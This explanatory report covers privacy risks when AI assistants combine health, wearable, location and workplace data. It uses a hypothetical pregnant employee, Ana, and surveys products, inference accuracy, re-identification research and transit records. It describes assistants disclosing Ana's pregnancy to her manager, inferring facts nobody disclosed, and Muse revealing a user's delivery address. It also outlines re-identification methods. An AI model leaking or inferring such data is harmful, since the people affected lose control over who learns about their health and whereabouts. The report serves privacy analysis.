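# Privacy risks when AI assistants combine health, location and workplace data

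## What data can AI assistants now combine, and why does the combination matter?

An AI assistant, or agent, is a system built on a language model that reads a person's data through software tools and can act on it, such as by sending a message or booking a trip. Earlier voice assistants mostly played songs and gave the weather. The assistants available at the end of 2026 can read medical records, heart-rate readings from watches, calendars, email and purchase histories, often for the same user. Combining these data creates a privacy problem because people have different expectations about who may know what in different contexts, such as medical care and work. A patient tells her doctor things she would not tell her manager. An assistant that draws on several contexts can carry a fact from one into another, or infer a fact that the user never told anyone.

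Ana, a hypothetical logistics planner, is in early pregnancy and has not told her employer. She wears a smartwatch, uses a personal AI assistant at home and her employer's assistant at work, and travels with a city transit app. Her watch records her pulse and sleep, the transit app records her journeys, and her work calendar shows her absences. A colleague who glanced at any one of these records would probably learn little, but an assistant with access to all of them could learn much more.

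### How data reaches an assistant

Users type some of this data themselves. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that users disclose health information when they mention waking up anxious about a cardiology appointment, and business secrets when they ask for help with a company's loan terms.

Connectors, which let an assistant read or control other services, supply much more. They often use the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for attaching tools to language models. HealthEx, a company that retrieves American patients' medical records, offers a connector for Anthropic's assistant Claude. Anthropic's directory page, *HealthEx*, lists nine tools, including separate ones for medications, lab results and allergies, and a broad one for health records. According to HLTH (2026), a health-industry events company, Claude fetches only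 the parts of a record needed to answer a question. This limits how much data enters the model, provided Claude picks a narrow tool over the broad one. Anthropic warns users that it cannot verify that outside developers' connectors will work as intended or stay the same.

On a phone, the operating system controls what data an app may read. Apple Health on iPhones and Health Connect on Android phones store readings from watches, rings and fitness apps, so one permission can give an app access to data from several devices. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (November 2026) explains that to link a Garmin watch or an Oura ring, the user sets the device's app to share data with the phone's store, then lets ChatGPT read chosen categories from it.

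Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (2025) contrasts AI assistants with ordinary apps. A navigation app asks for location because it gives directions. An assistant that tells Ana's friends she is running late needs her location, calendar, contacts and messaging app together, and it becomes more useful with each source added. Privacy International, a campaigning charity, expects developers to remove as much friction as they can, which here means reducing the user's own consent and involvement.

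An assistant can also read the screen, which bypasses the boundaries between apps. Microsoft's Recall, launched in May 2024, takes a snapshot of a Windows screen every few seconds so that users can later find what they saw. According to Privacy International, the first version kept messages in its database after users deleted them from an email or chat app. Microsoft then made the feature opt-in and encrypted the database. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont found in April 2025 that the relaunched version still captured disappearing messages. If Ana tells a friend about her pregnancy in such a message, the friend's computer may keep a snapshot of it.

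With persistent memory, an assistant can use information from one session in later ones, even after the user disconnects the source of that information. ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced medical data, but it can create them from conversations that use the data. If the user disconnects the source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, while information in the conversation history remains until the user deletes those conversations.

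AI assistants can also get data from other agents. Amazon describes its Health AI as a team of programs in which a core agent talks to the patient, sub-agents handle particular jobs, auditor agents review conversations as they happen and sentinel agents watch over the whole system. What a patient types into one chat window can therefore reach several agents. Data could also pass between agents run by different organisations. If Ana's personal assistant messages her employer's assistant to move a meeting, the message becomes input to a system her employer runs.

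### The products at the end of 2026

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that people message in its own app or in WhatsApp and that can send email, open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate and make purchases. It keeps working after the user closes the app and remembers details that the user mentioned only once. In Meta's example, Muse recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends them invitations to a dinner party. Those restrictions can include allergies, which are health information, and the friends may not know that Muse holds it.

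Muse and its user's data sit on a dedicated virtual machine in the cloud. A separate program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something. Meta says it does not share conversations with its advertising systems, but it trains its models on users' interactions unless they opt out. At launch, Meta also said it would release a version later in the year that is encrypted with a key only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". The standard version evidently lacks that protection.

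Critics objected quickly. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reported that Patrick Wardle, a co-founder of the Apple-security nonprofit Objective-See, advised people not to install Muse because the access it needs could let attackers take over a user's digital life unseen. Amazon blocked Muse from its shopping site. In *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, points out that the word "agent" may suggest a duty to work in the user's best interest, but the software has no such duty. The same is true of every product of this kind.

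OpenAI's rival personal agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Fortune's December 2026 article *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* reports that OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive plans and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. In late November OpenAI was rolling out its health feature in Dots, which can give an agent that writes emails access to medical records.

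That health feature has four close competitors. In *The health AI agent rush*, Théodore Christakis, a legal scholar at the University of Grenoble Alpes, counts five launches between 7 January and 19 March 2026, by OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity. He found that they work in much the same way. Each takes medical records through an intermediary such as HealthEx and adds readings from wearables and wellness apps. All five were available only in the United States.

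These products differ in detail. Microsoft's draws on more than 50 wearable devices and on records from over 50,000 American hospitals and other providers (Gross, Hames and colleagues, *Introducing Copilot Health*, 2026). It reads a connected record during a conversation without storing it (Microsoft, *About Copilot Health*), whereas ChatGPT syncs a copy. Perplexity lets its general agent tool, Perplexity Computer, use health data to build fitness and nutrition plans (MacRumors, *Perplexity Can Now Access Your Apple Health Data to Answer Medical Questions*, 2026). Anthropic included its connections for individuals in a larger package for hospitals and insurers. Amazon's assistant can see relevant health purchases on Amazon, such as vitamins, which in Ana's case might include folic acid.

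| Product | Who can use it | What it can read | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in ChatGPT (at first ChatGPT Health) | US users on Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans | Apple Health, Health Connect, US provider portals, One Medical, Function Health lab tests | November 2026, OpenAI |
| Claude for Healthcare (personal connections) | US Pro and Max subscribers, in beta | HealthEx records, Function lab tests, Apple Health, Health Connect | January 2026, Anthropic |
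| Amazon Health AI | US customers, in stages | Records from the national Health Information Exchange, health purchases on Amazon | March 2026, Amazon |
| Copilot Health | US adults with a personal Microsoft 365 subscription, in preview | HealthEx records, wearables, Function lab tests | August 2026, Microsoft |
| Perplexity Health | US Pro and Max subscribers first | Medical records, lab results, wearable data through Apple Health | March 2026, MacRumors |

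### Why people want the data combined

Health advice can do harm if it doesn't account for a person's medication, allergies or existing conditions. Christakis cites research on personal health agents that therefore treats access to medical history as a safety requirement rather than a convenience. If an assistant has no record that Ana is pregnant, it may recommend a medicine that pregnant women should avoid. In Amazon's example, a patient with asthma develops a cough in flu season, and the useful follow-up questions depend on the diagnosis, current medication and past flare-ups.

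People also mix health data with other data out of habit. OpenAI at first confined health data to a separate area of ChatGPT, but more than 70 per cent of the health conversations of people with access took place outside it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). An allergy matters when someone asks for a restaurant or a recipe, for example, and few people open a separate area first.

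In a 2026 American Medical Association survey that Christakis quotes, 68 per cent of physicians were comfortable with patients using AI for medication questions, but 49 per cent opposed patients using it to interpret pathology results.

The argument for combining data is stronger than the evidence so far that these products improve anyone's health. OpenAI's case at launch rested on a user's testimonial, testing by physicians and its models' scores on health tasks. More data also does not stop a model from misreading it. The Next Web's *Perplexity has launched Perplexity Health* cites a Washington Post investigation which found that ChatGPT was prone to reporting health information that the data did not support.

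### What the companies promise

Christakis compared the five health products across 16 dimensions and measured them against "sealed mode", his own standard for sensitive conversations. Sealed mode has six parts: no training on the conversation, no advertising, personalisation that stays inside the sensitive area, strict storage limits, minimal human review, and encryption that constrains even the provider.

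All five companies promise not to train their foundation models on health data, to keep it separate from ordinary chats, and to encrypt it in transit and in storage. None offers encryption that would limit its own ability to read the conversations. This matters when a litigant or government demands them, and a US court has already ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT logs in copyright litigation. Christakis found the limits on staff access vague or undocumented at four of the five companies. None of the five had published a detailed security architecture or submitted to independent verification. Microsoft holds an outside certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, which is less than he asks for. Microsoft now states a default storage period of 18 months for health conversations, which is more specific than the terms he described.

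Christakis reads the promise not to train AI on health data as narrower than it sounds, because a company can keep it and still use the data for product analytics, quality improvement or aggregate statistics. Amazon says it trains its Health AI models on "abstracted patterns" without directly identifying information, so many patients' questions about drug interactions may shape later answers. Companies can also change their policies at any time.

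In January 2026, OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that health information and memories would "never flow back" into other chats, and that it would not train its foundation models on conversations in the health area. In July, it dropped the separation and let ChatGPT use connected health records in any conversation, though by default ChatGPT asked first. OpenAI said it would not train on conversations that used those records, whatever the user's general training setting.

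By 19 November, OpenAI had dropped that second assurance as well. Under its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), the company still does not train foundation models on the synced records themselves or use them to target advertising. But it may use conversations that refer to the records, and content derived from them, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. The default permission had also changed from asking each time to "Allow low-risk actions", a level listed above "Allow read actions", so ChatGPT can apparently now consult the records without asking unless the user changes the setting.

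Some protection remains. OpenAI says that it runs extra checks before ChatGPT takes an action in another service that could disclose health information, and ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm some sensitive actions. Users who want the separation that the January design provided automatically now have to arrange it themselves, which they can do by setting up a project whose memories stay inside it.

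In the United States, little besides the companies' own terms holds them to these promises. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the cybersecurity news site The Record that HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, does not protect records that a patient shares with ChatGPT Health, so only OpenAI's own disclosures and promises bind the company.

The promises also cover only data that passes through the health product. Christakis points out that hundreds of millions of people already discuss their health with chatbots without connecting any record. The same gap exists with general agents. If Ana has let Muse read her inbox and her clinic emails her a scan date, Muse processes the date as ordinary email. Meta's launch announcement contains no separate rules for health information.

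### When a flow of information is wrong

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in 2004, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the context in which the person shared the information. This test works better than sorting facts into private and public and telling assistants to guard the private ones, because Ana wants her doctor to know about the pregnancy and may want her assistant to know as well. To judge a flow, one describes five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the condition under which it moves. The table compares what Ana tells her doctor with an email that her personal assistant might write to her manager.

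| Element | Ana at the clinic | The assistant's email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana | Her personal assistant |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Her manager |
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Type of information | Her pregnancy | Her pregnancy |
| Condition | In confidence, for her care | To explain a missed meeting |

The fact is the same in both columns. The email is wrong because the recipient has changed and nobody asked Ana. The same email would have been fine if she had told the assistant to give her manager the news, so the condition alone can determine whether the email is acceptable. The theory is less helpful where norms have not yet formed. People have long-standing expectations about doctors and managers, but hardly any about whether a company that runs an assistant counts as a recipient of everything the assistant reads.

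Four things can happen to Ana's data in a day. In the morning, she asks her personal assistant which evening is free for dinner. It loads her calendar for the whole week, including an entry for a scan, and answers "Thursday". This is exposure, because the model's input contains more personal data than the task needs, even though the answer does not repeat it.

Later she asks the assistant to decline a meeting that clashes with the scan, and it emails her manager that she has an antenatal appointment. This is leakage, in which an assistant's output or action discloses personal data to a recipient who should not have it. Asking her to confirm the email before sending it might have prevented the leak, but would not have prevented the morning's exposure.

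Aggregation means bringing together data from several contexts to learn more than each source reveals alone. An assistant might collect a woman's pulse readings, her trips to a stop beside the hospital and her order of folic acid. Privacy International gives a milder example, in which a music service may know that someone is playing a list called "depressing songs", but an assistant can check this against their latest text messages and work out why.

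In the evening, the assistant suggests a prenatal yoga class, although Ana has never mentioned a pregnancy to it. This is inference, which means working out a fact that nobody disclosed. Deleting the calendar entry would not have prevented it, because data from the watch, the transit app and the shopping order also point to the pregnancy.

An inference can also be false. In July 2026 the journalist Amanda Caswell reported, in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*, that the assistant had wrongly told her she was pregnant. If her employer had seen the same output, Caswell would have had to deny at work that she was pregnant.

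## What can be inferred from wearable health signals?

A smartwatch measures light, movement and temperature. Everything else, from a resting pulse to a possible pregnancy, is calculated from those measurements, and each step can introduce errors.

### From the sensor to a daily figure

The optical sensor on the back of a watch shines light into the skin and measures how much returns. Blood absorbs some of the light, so slightly less returns each time a heartbeat pushes more blood into the small vessels of the wrist. Engineers call this technique photoplethysmography, or PPG.

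Software finds the beats and times the gaps between them. If five gaps last 1.00, 0.96, 1.04, 0.98 and 1.02 seconds, the average is one second, so the pulse is 60 beats a minute. The standard deviation of those gaps, about 28 milliseconds, is a common measure of heart-rate variability. Resting heart rate comes from periods when the wearer is still. Some manufacturers use sleep and others use quiet moments in the day.

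The accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, many times a second. Walking produces a regular rhythm, which software counts as steps. A long stretch with little movement and a slow pulse probably means sleep, so its start and end give the wearer's bedtime and waking time. A temperature sensor measures skin temperature at the wrist, mostly at night, when weather and clothing interfere less, and software compares each night with the wearer's own average. Body temperature rises slightly after ovulation and usually falls again before the next period. If Ana's temperature stays raised for several weeks, she may be pregnant.

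A loose strap or a moving arm disturbs a wearable's optical signal. *The Dilemma of Analyzing Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* explains that researchers have not agreed on the best way to convert wrist acceleration into energy use or time spent at different intensities. Two devices can therefore produce different activity estimates for the same day.

### From daily figures to a condition

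*Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apple researchers, shows how much a model can extract from Apple Watch and iPhone data. The researchers used about 2.5 billion hours of data from 161,855 people in the United States who had joined a heart study and agreed to share their records. The data covered 27 measures, including steps, walking speed, resting heart rate, breathing rate, overnight wrist temperature and weight.

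The researchers made a table for each week of a person's data, with 168 hourly rows and a column for each measure. Another 27 columns marked which readings were missing, so the table also recorded the hours when someone took the watch off. A neural network then condensed the table into a short list of numbers called an embedding.

In the main training, which used no diagnoses, the researchers adjusted the network until two weeks of data from the same person gave similar embeddings and weeks from different people gave different ones. They then used health information from surveys and medical records to fit a simple formula that turns an embedding into a score for one condition. Because this step needs far less data than the main training, they could reuse the network for 57 tasks, including predicting age, past illnesses and whether someone takes antidepressants or beta blockers.

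The researchers also tested an earlier Apple model that reads the raw pulse signal, both alone and together with the new one. The table shows results for four conditions that change over time. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen week with the condition higher than a randomly chosen week without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

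| Condition | Weekly averages plus age, sex and body mass index | Behaviour model | Pulse model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.921 |
| Diabetes | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.829 | 0.828 |
| Respiratory infection | 0.632 | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.763 |
| Injury | 0.608 | 0.680 | 0.673 | 0.688 |

Pregnancy detection improved most with the combination, because pregnancy changes both the body and how a person moves. Ordinary averages, shown in the first column, reached 0.804 for pregnancy without a large neural network. Apple has not released its model, but the 27 measures are standard data types in HealthKit, the software behind Apple Health. An assistant with permission to read Apple Health can receive the same kinds of data.

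The study has limits that matter for Ana. Its participants were volunteers who owned Apple devices, and women were underrepresented. Participants reported many of the labels themselves, and Erturk and colleagues do not know how well the model would work with other makers' devices. The study also gives only one score for pregnancy, so readers cannot compare the model's performance in early and late months. Gait changes mostly later in pregnancy, so Ana's pregnancy is presumably harder to detect in the first weeks.

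Sleep recordings support a wider range of predictions, though the best-known results come from clinical recordings rather than watches. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) describes SleepFM, a model trained on 585,000 hours of brain activity, heart rhythm, muscle activity and breathing recorded from about 65,000 people during sleep. From one night of data, SleepFM predicted the later onset of 130 conditions with a C-index of at least 0.75, including dementia (0.85) and heart failure (0.80). The C-index is the share of pairs of people whom the model ranks in the right order of risk.

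In September, a successor, *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (Thapa, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reported 188 conditions above the same threshold in two American health systems. Its model also uses age, sex and body mass index, which account for much of its accuracy. Across 939 conditions, those three facts alone gave an average C-index of 0.683 in one health system and 0.665 in the other. Adding the sleep recording raised the averages to 0.721 and 0.706. For 55 of the 188 conditions, a stricter test did not show that the sleep recording improved prediction.

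Sleep data improved predictions more for some conditions that people have reason to hide. For addiction and other substance disorders, predictions from age, sex and body mass index alone were barely better than chance, scoring about 0.54 in both health systems. The full model, which included sleep data, scored 0.67 in one system and 0.68 in the other.

Thapa and colleagues also tested SleepFM-2 on data from wearables. It sorted sleep into five stages much less accurately with a wrist pulse sensor (a score of 0.53) than with clinical recordings (0.72 to 0.82). The researchers also derived approximate breathing and heartbeat signals from wrist acceleration and fed them to the model, which then predicted disease in UK Biobank, a large British health study, about as well as models built specifically for accelerometers. A permission that covers only motion data can therefore give access to information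 about the heart and lungs.

### What language models add

Apple's model scores one condition at a time, whereas a language model can combine wearable data with a medical record and explain in plain words what the figures may mean. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built by Google researchers that does this. One part writes and runs code to analyse the wearable data, another interprets the results using medical records and medical knowledge, and a third coaches the user. In the paper's example, a user asks about their biggest sleep problem. The system replies that deep sleep makes up only 12.7 per cent of their sleep, connects this with a low "readiness" score and asks about their bedtime routine.

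The prototype uses code for calculations because language models process numbers as pieces of text and are poor at reading long runs of them, which Heydari and colleagues call "a significant challenge". An accelerometer that takes 25 readings a second produces 720,000 for each axis in an eight-hour night. Code can average these exactly, while a model that reads them directly may give a plausible but wrong figure.

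The prototype ran on Gemini 2.0 models, which Google has since replaced, and newer models are better at writing code. However, correct calculations can still give misleading results if the measurements are bad. If Ana's watch spent a week on its charger, the code will average the remaining nights, and the assistant may present the result as her average for the whole month. It may also compare her figure with a norm that researchers calculated differently.

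The main change for privacy is that inference takes less effort. Apple's researchers needed examples of known pregnancies to fit their formula. A general assistant already has medical knowledge, so if Ana asks why she is tired, it could connect her raised pulse with the folic acid she ordered and guess that she is pregnant. It is unclear how often such guesses are right. The Google team tested how well its system could suggest diagnoses from symptoms that users described, not from a pulse reading and a shopping order.

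### How often a positive result is right

An AUROC measures how well a model ranks people or weeks, but not how often the model is right when it flags someone as pregnant. The share of flags that are correct depends on prevalence (the share of users who are pregnant), sensitivity (the share of pregnant users the model flags) and specificity (the share of other users it does not flag).

Suppose an assistant checks 10,000 users, of whom 2 per cent are pregnant, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent. These are illustrative numbers, not measurements of any product. Of the 200 pregnant users, the assistant flags 180. Of the 9,800 others, it wrongly flags 10 per cent, or 980. That makes 1,160 flags, of which 180 are right:

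180 ÷ (180 + 980) ≈ 15.5 per cent

A model that is right for 90 per cent of users is wrong about most of those it flags as pregnant, because far more users are not pregnant. Even the 90 per cent figure is generous. If the scores of pregnant and other users follow bell curves of equal width, Apple's AUROC of 0.921 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 84 per cent, and a positive result would be right slightly less than 10 per cent of the time.

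The share of flags that are correct depends on how common pregnancy is in the group. If 10 per cent of users were pregnant, half of the flags would be correct at the original 90 per cent figures. An assistant that knows a user's age and sex can narrow the group to one where pregnancy is more common, and evidence from another source, such as trips to a clinic, can also raise the starting probability. With prevalence back at 2 per cent, raising specificity to 99 per cent would make about 65 per cent of the flags correct.

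Repeated checks increase the number of people wrongly flagged. A watch collects data all the time, so an assistant could check for pregnancy every week. If each check wrongly flagged 10 per cent of users who are not pregnant, and errors were independent from one week to the next, ten weekly checks would wrongly flag 65 per cent of these users at least once. Real errors tend to recur in the same people, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 10 per cent.

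A weak inference can still harm the person it is right about. In the first example, a flag raises the probability that Ana is pregnant from 2 to 15.5 per cent, almost eightfold. A manager choosing staff for a year-long project might leave her off because of the flag, without waiting for the proper test a doctor would want before acting.

### What a wrong inference can do

The same manager could harm someone who is not pregnant. Suppose one of the 980 people wrongly flagged is Ana's colleague, and the manager learns of the flag and gives the project to somebody else. The colleague loses the same opportunity Ana would have lost, because the decision depends on what the manager believes. She may never find out about the inference, and then she cannot correct it.

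If an employee learns that her wearable data was wrongly taken as a sign of pregnancy, she may have to disclose something else about her health to show that she isn't pregnant. Her pulse might be high because of a thyroid condition, or her temperature might have changed because of fertility treatment. Amanda Caswell, the journalist whom ChatGPT wrongly told she was pregnant, could say in an article that she wasn't, but an employee may not want to discuss the subject with a manager at all.

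A warning about a particular disease may name the wrong disease but still correctly indicate that the person's health is poor. Thapa and colleagues compared SleepFM-2's risk scores for hundreds of diseases and found that, after removing the effects of age, sex and body mass index, a single shared factor accounted for more than half of the variation. People with a high score for one disease tended to have high scores for nearly all of them. An insurer or employer might find this evidence of poor general health just as interesting as a specific disease.

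Missing a condition can also put users at risk. In the example, the assistant fails to flag 20 pregnant users. If it treats the absence of a flag as proof that they are not pregnant, its advice on medicines may be unsafe for them.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the result is used. If a watch detects a possible cardiac arrest, the chance to save a life may justify the risk of an unnecessary call. An assistant that passes a guess about pregnancy to an employer offers no such benefit. Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026), in *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, warn of reputational, financial and legal harm when others use raw sensor data to infer someone's behaviour or health. Both correct and incorrect guesses can lead to these harms, even if the law doesn't count them as health data.

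### Recognising a person from a body signal

Companies and researchers share wearable data after removing names, but the recordings still contain each wearer's way of moving. This may allow re-identification, which means linking a record back to the person. Device makers and exercise-focused social networks have nevertheless maintained that sharing this data poses no privacy risk, according to *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*.

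Suppose Ana gives her watch data anonymously to a study of early pregnancy, and her employer runs a wellness scheme that collects movement data under her name. Anyone with both datasets could look for the anonymous recording that most resembles the named one. A match would reveal that she is in the pregnancy study.

*WristPrint* (Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of attack on 353 full-time employees who had worn a wrist sensor for ten weeks in a project on predicting job performance. The researchers cut each recording into 20-second pieces and trained a neural network to place pieces from the same person close together and those from different people far apart. To identify the person in a new recording, their program averaged its results over many pieces and reported either the best match or no match. Apple's researchers trained their health model on a similar principle,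 so a model that is good at detecting conditions may also be good at telling people apart.

Saleheen and colleagues put the average re-identification risk at 96 per cent with one day of data. The figure combines two kinds of success, finding the right record when the person is in the database and reporting no match when the person is not, so it is not the percentage of people the program found.

On a typical day, participants in the study wore the device for about ten hours and were almost still for eight of them. Data recorded during movement revealed the most. Six minutes of exercise carried about as much privacy risk as 40 minutes of walking, and half an hour of walking carried about as much as eight hours of sitting still.

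Other studies have identified people from much less data. *Does de-identification of data from wearable Biometric Monitoring Technologies...* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 72 studies of identification from wearable sensors. Among those that reported how much recording was enough, the amount ranged from 1 to 300 seconds. One study identified people in a group of 34 with 99.2 per cent accuracy from 30 seconds of wrist movement during typing. Walking is especially distinctive, and Nebeker and colleagues cite a system that needed fewer than ten steps to identify someone.

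Results from pulse signals are more mixed. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) lists seven studies that identified people from wearable recordings, mostly of the pulse, with 56 to 97 per cent accuracy.

These numbers come from conditions that favour the attacker. All but four of the studies that Chikwetu and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 100 participants. Most collected their data in one session or a few close together, so they show little about whether a person remains recognisable years later. Every study also started with a complete list of its participants, and it is much easier to work out which of 34 known people typed a sentence than to identify a stranger.

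In *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data*, Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a Boston hospital's electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They then tested whether the network could match a known patient's ECG to another from the same patient in a set of anonymous ones.

| Anonymous ECGs searched | Correct match | Correct match when sex and age decade are known | Random guess |
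|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.2% | 91.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 62.6% | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 60.6% | 0.01% |
| 20,000 | 40.0% | 54.7% | 0.005% |

The network's success rate in the largest set was 40 per cent, half its rate in the smallest but still 8,000 times better than guessing. Knowing only the patient's sex and approximate age recovers much of the loss. The network's confidence ratings also help show which matches to trust. In searches of 1,000 ECGs, it rated 29 per cent of its answers as high-confidence, and at least 97 per cent of those were correct. However, the right patient was always in the set, which a real attacker could not assume, and the tests used hospital ECGs, which use more electrodes than a watch has.

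As in the pregnancy example, most matches can be false when few of the people being checked are in the database. With an hour of walking data, WristPrint correctly matched 94 per cent of the people who were in its database and wrongly matched 1.75 per cent of those who were not. Suppose an attacker had recordings from a million named people and compared them all with an anonymous database of 226 of them, the size used in the experiment. At the same error rates, the program would produce about 212 correct matches and 17,500 false ones, so only about one match in 80 would be right. The attacker could require closer matches, but would then miss more of the people in the database.

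Saleheen and colleagues also estimated that walking patterns vary enough to distinguish about 72 million billion people, far more than have ever lived. This is a theoretical figure derived from the spread of patterns among 353 people, and the measured rate of false matches is a better guide to what an attacker could do now. The researchers used data from the same device for each person and did not test recognition beyond ten weeks. They list pregnancy among the events that might change how someone moves, so Ana could become harder to match as her pregnancy advances.

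Some researchers already consider the privacy risk serious enough to restrict access to their data. *A multimodal dataset of real world mobility activities in Parkinson’s disease* has some openly available data, but its wrist recordings are released only on application because the possibility of re-identification conflicted with participants' consent.

Keeping ECG recordings private may not be enough to protect patients if other people can use a model trained on them. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tried to tell from a model's outputs whether a particular person's ECGs had been in its training data. They succeeded most often when the training group was small or came from one institution. If everyone in the group had the same disease, identifying someone as a member would reveal their diagnosis.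 But the comparison group came from other datasets, so some of this success may have come from recognising the hospital's equipment rather than the patient.

Hallaj and colleagues use "pseudo-reidentification" to mean finding a pattern unique to one person without knowing who that person is. Someone can name the person only by linking the pattern to a record that includes their name. Someone analyzing a stranger's data may be unable to get such a record, but the maker of Ana's watch, her assistant's provider and an employer with a wellness scheme may each already have one.

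## What do location and city data add?

A raised pulse on Ana's watch has many possible causes. If location data also shows that she visited an antenatal clinic three times in two months, an assistant's guess that she is pregnant becomes much stronger, because there are few other reasons for those visits. The location data can come from her phone, the city's systems, or even a delivery address.

### What a city records

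Fare systems record individual passengers. Transport for London (TfL) stores the place, date and time whenever someone travels with a contactless card, according to its *Contactless payment* page. For planning, TfL replaces the card's details with a reference number and does not combine the journeys with CCTV or anything else that could identify the passenger. For fare enforcement, it may combine them with other data, and *Revenue protection, penalty fares and prosecutions* lists journey history, CCTV, staff body cameras, credit reference agencies and the electoral roll among its sources. Because the data needed to identify many passengers exists, their privacy depends on TfL's rules about what the data can be used for. TfL can also hold records about drivers and cyclists, since it runs the Congestion Charge and the cycle hire scheme, as *Your information rights* explains.

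New York's tap-to-pay system, OMNY, logs when and where riders enter the subway or a bus. According to *On MTA, You Can Ride But You Can't Hide*, a critique by the campaign group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, OMNY links these entries to payment details and other personal data, such as a name and home address. Subway riders do not tap when they leave, so the record lacks their destination, but their next tap, for the journey home, often reveals it.

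The type of ticket affects who learns of a journey. According to TransitCenter's *Do Not Track*, a guide for transit agencies, an agency usually controls all the data from cards it issues itself. When riders tap a bank card, payment companies also handle some of the data. Parking apps, which contractors often run, need a number plate, a place and a time. A connected car usually reports its position to the manufacturer, so the city may never receive that data.

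Cities also have sensors that observe people who have not bought or signed up for anything. *CityOS* (Cavicchioli, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites street kiosks in New York whose operator failed to anonymise the identifiers of passing devices, and sensor-equipped poles in Barcelona. Other sensors collect far less. A counter on New York's Williamsburg Bridge gives a bicycle count every 15 minutes, which reveals almost nothing about any one cyclist.

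These systems are in use, but the fear that a city will combine their data into a single file tracking each resident from camera to camera is mostly about the future. Cavicchioli and colleagues think pervasive tracking across places is not yet normal in most physical spaces. Sidewalk Labs' plan for a sensor-filled district in Toronto, one of the most ambitious of its kind, failed amid privacy concerns.

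### How an assistant gets the data

An assistant can get city data through a resident's own account, without access to the city's databases. TfL lets registered customers see their journeys online, so an agent that can open a browser and sign in as Ana could read them too. TfL separates Oyster card journeys from the card after about eight weeks, but an assistant with persistent memory could store them for longer.

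OMNY, New York's transit payment system, once let anyone who entered a credit card number see that card's trip history, without needing an account. The transit authority told News 12, for its report *Privacy experts*, that it had meant the feature as a convenience for riders without accounts and had disabled it. An assistant that held a card number for shopping could have used the same page to look up the card's trips.

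Tickets and parking receipts also arrive by email, where an assistant with access to the inbox can read them. In future, a personal assistant might deal directly with an agent run by the city. If Ana's assistant asked such an agent for a route that would get her to the antenatal clinic by ten o'clock, the city would learn about the appointment before she left home.

AI assistants can also infer location from data unrelated to travel. In September 2026, Emma Roth of The Verge connected her Gmail and Amazon accounts to Meta's Muse. According to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026), Muse then named the state where she was visiting her family. It told her it had found this in the shipping address of an Amazon order, so turning off GPS would not have prevented the inference.

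This is one reporter's experience, and it involved a state, not a street address. Muse's own explanation may also be unreliable, since chatbots can be wrong about how they reached an answer. But a delivery address is often a street address, and TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reported that a YouTuber complained later that month that Muse had given his to buyers on Facebook Marketplace. Amazon now blocks Muse from its shopping site, but Muse may still find delivery addresses in emailed order confirmations.

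Wi-Fi can also substitute for GPS, because phones constantly detect nearby routers and commercial services have recorded where many routers are. *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals*, a 2015 study of students, found that looking up the locations of about 20 routers per person was enough to locate someone 90 per cent of the time. Since then, Android has begun requiring apps to have location permission for most Wi-Fi scans.

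### From timestamps to home, work and clinic

Two simple rules are enough to guess where most people live and work. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) divide a map into squares and treat the square where a person appears most often between 10 pm and 6 am as home, and the square where they appear most often between 9 am and 5 pm as the workplace. These rules would mislabel a night nurse's home and workplace, but they suit Ana because she works office hours.

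Phone location data can identify the building where someone lives. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) first find the cell of about 111 by 76 metres that contains the most recorded positions. They then divide it into cells of about 11 by 8 metres and choose the one with the most positions. Averaging all the positions would work less well, because a few stray readings could shift the result to a neighbour's house.

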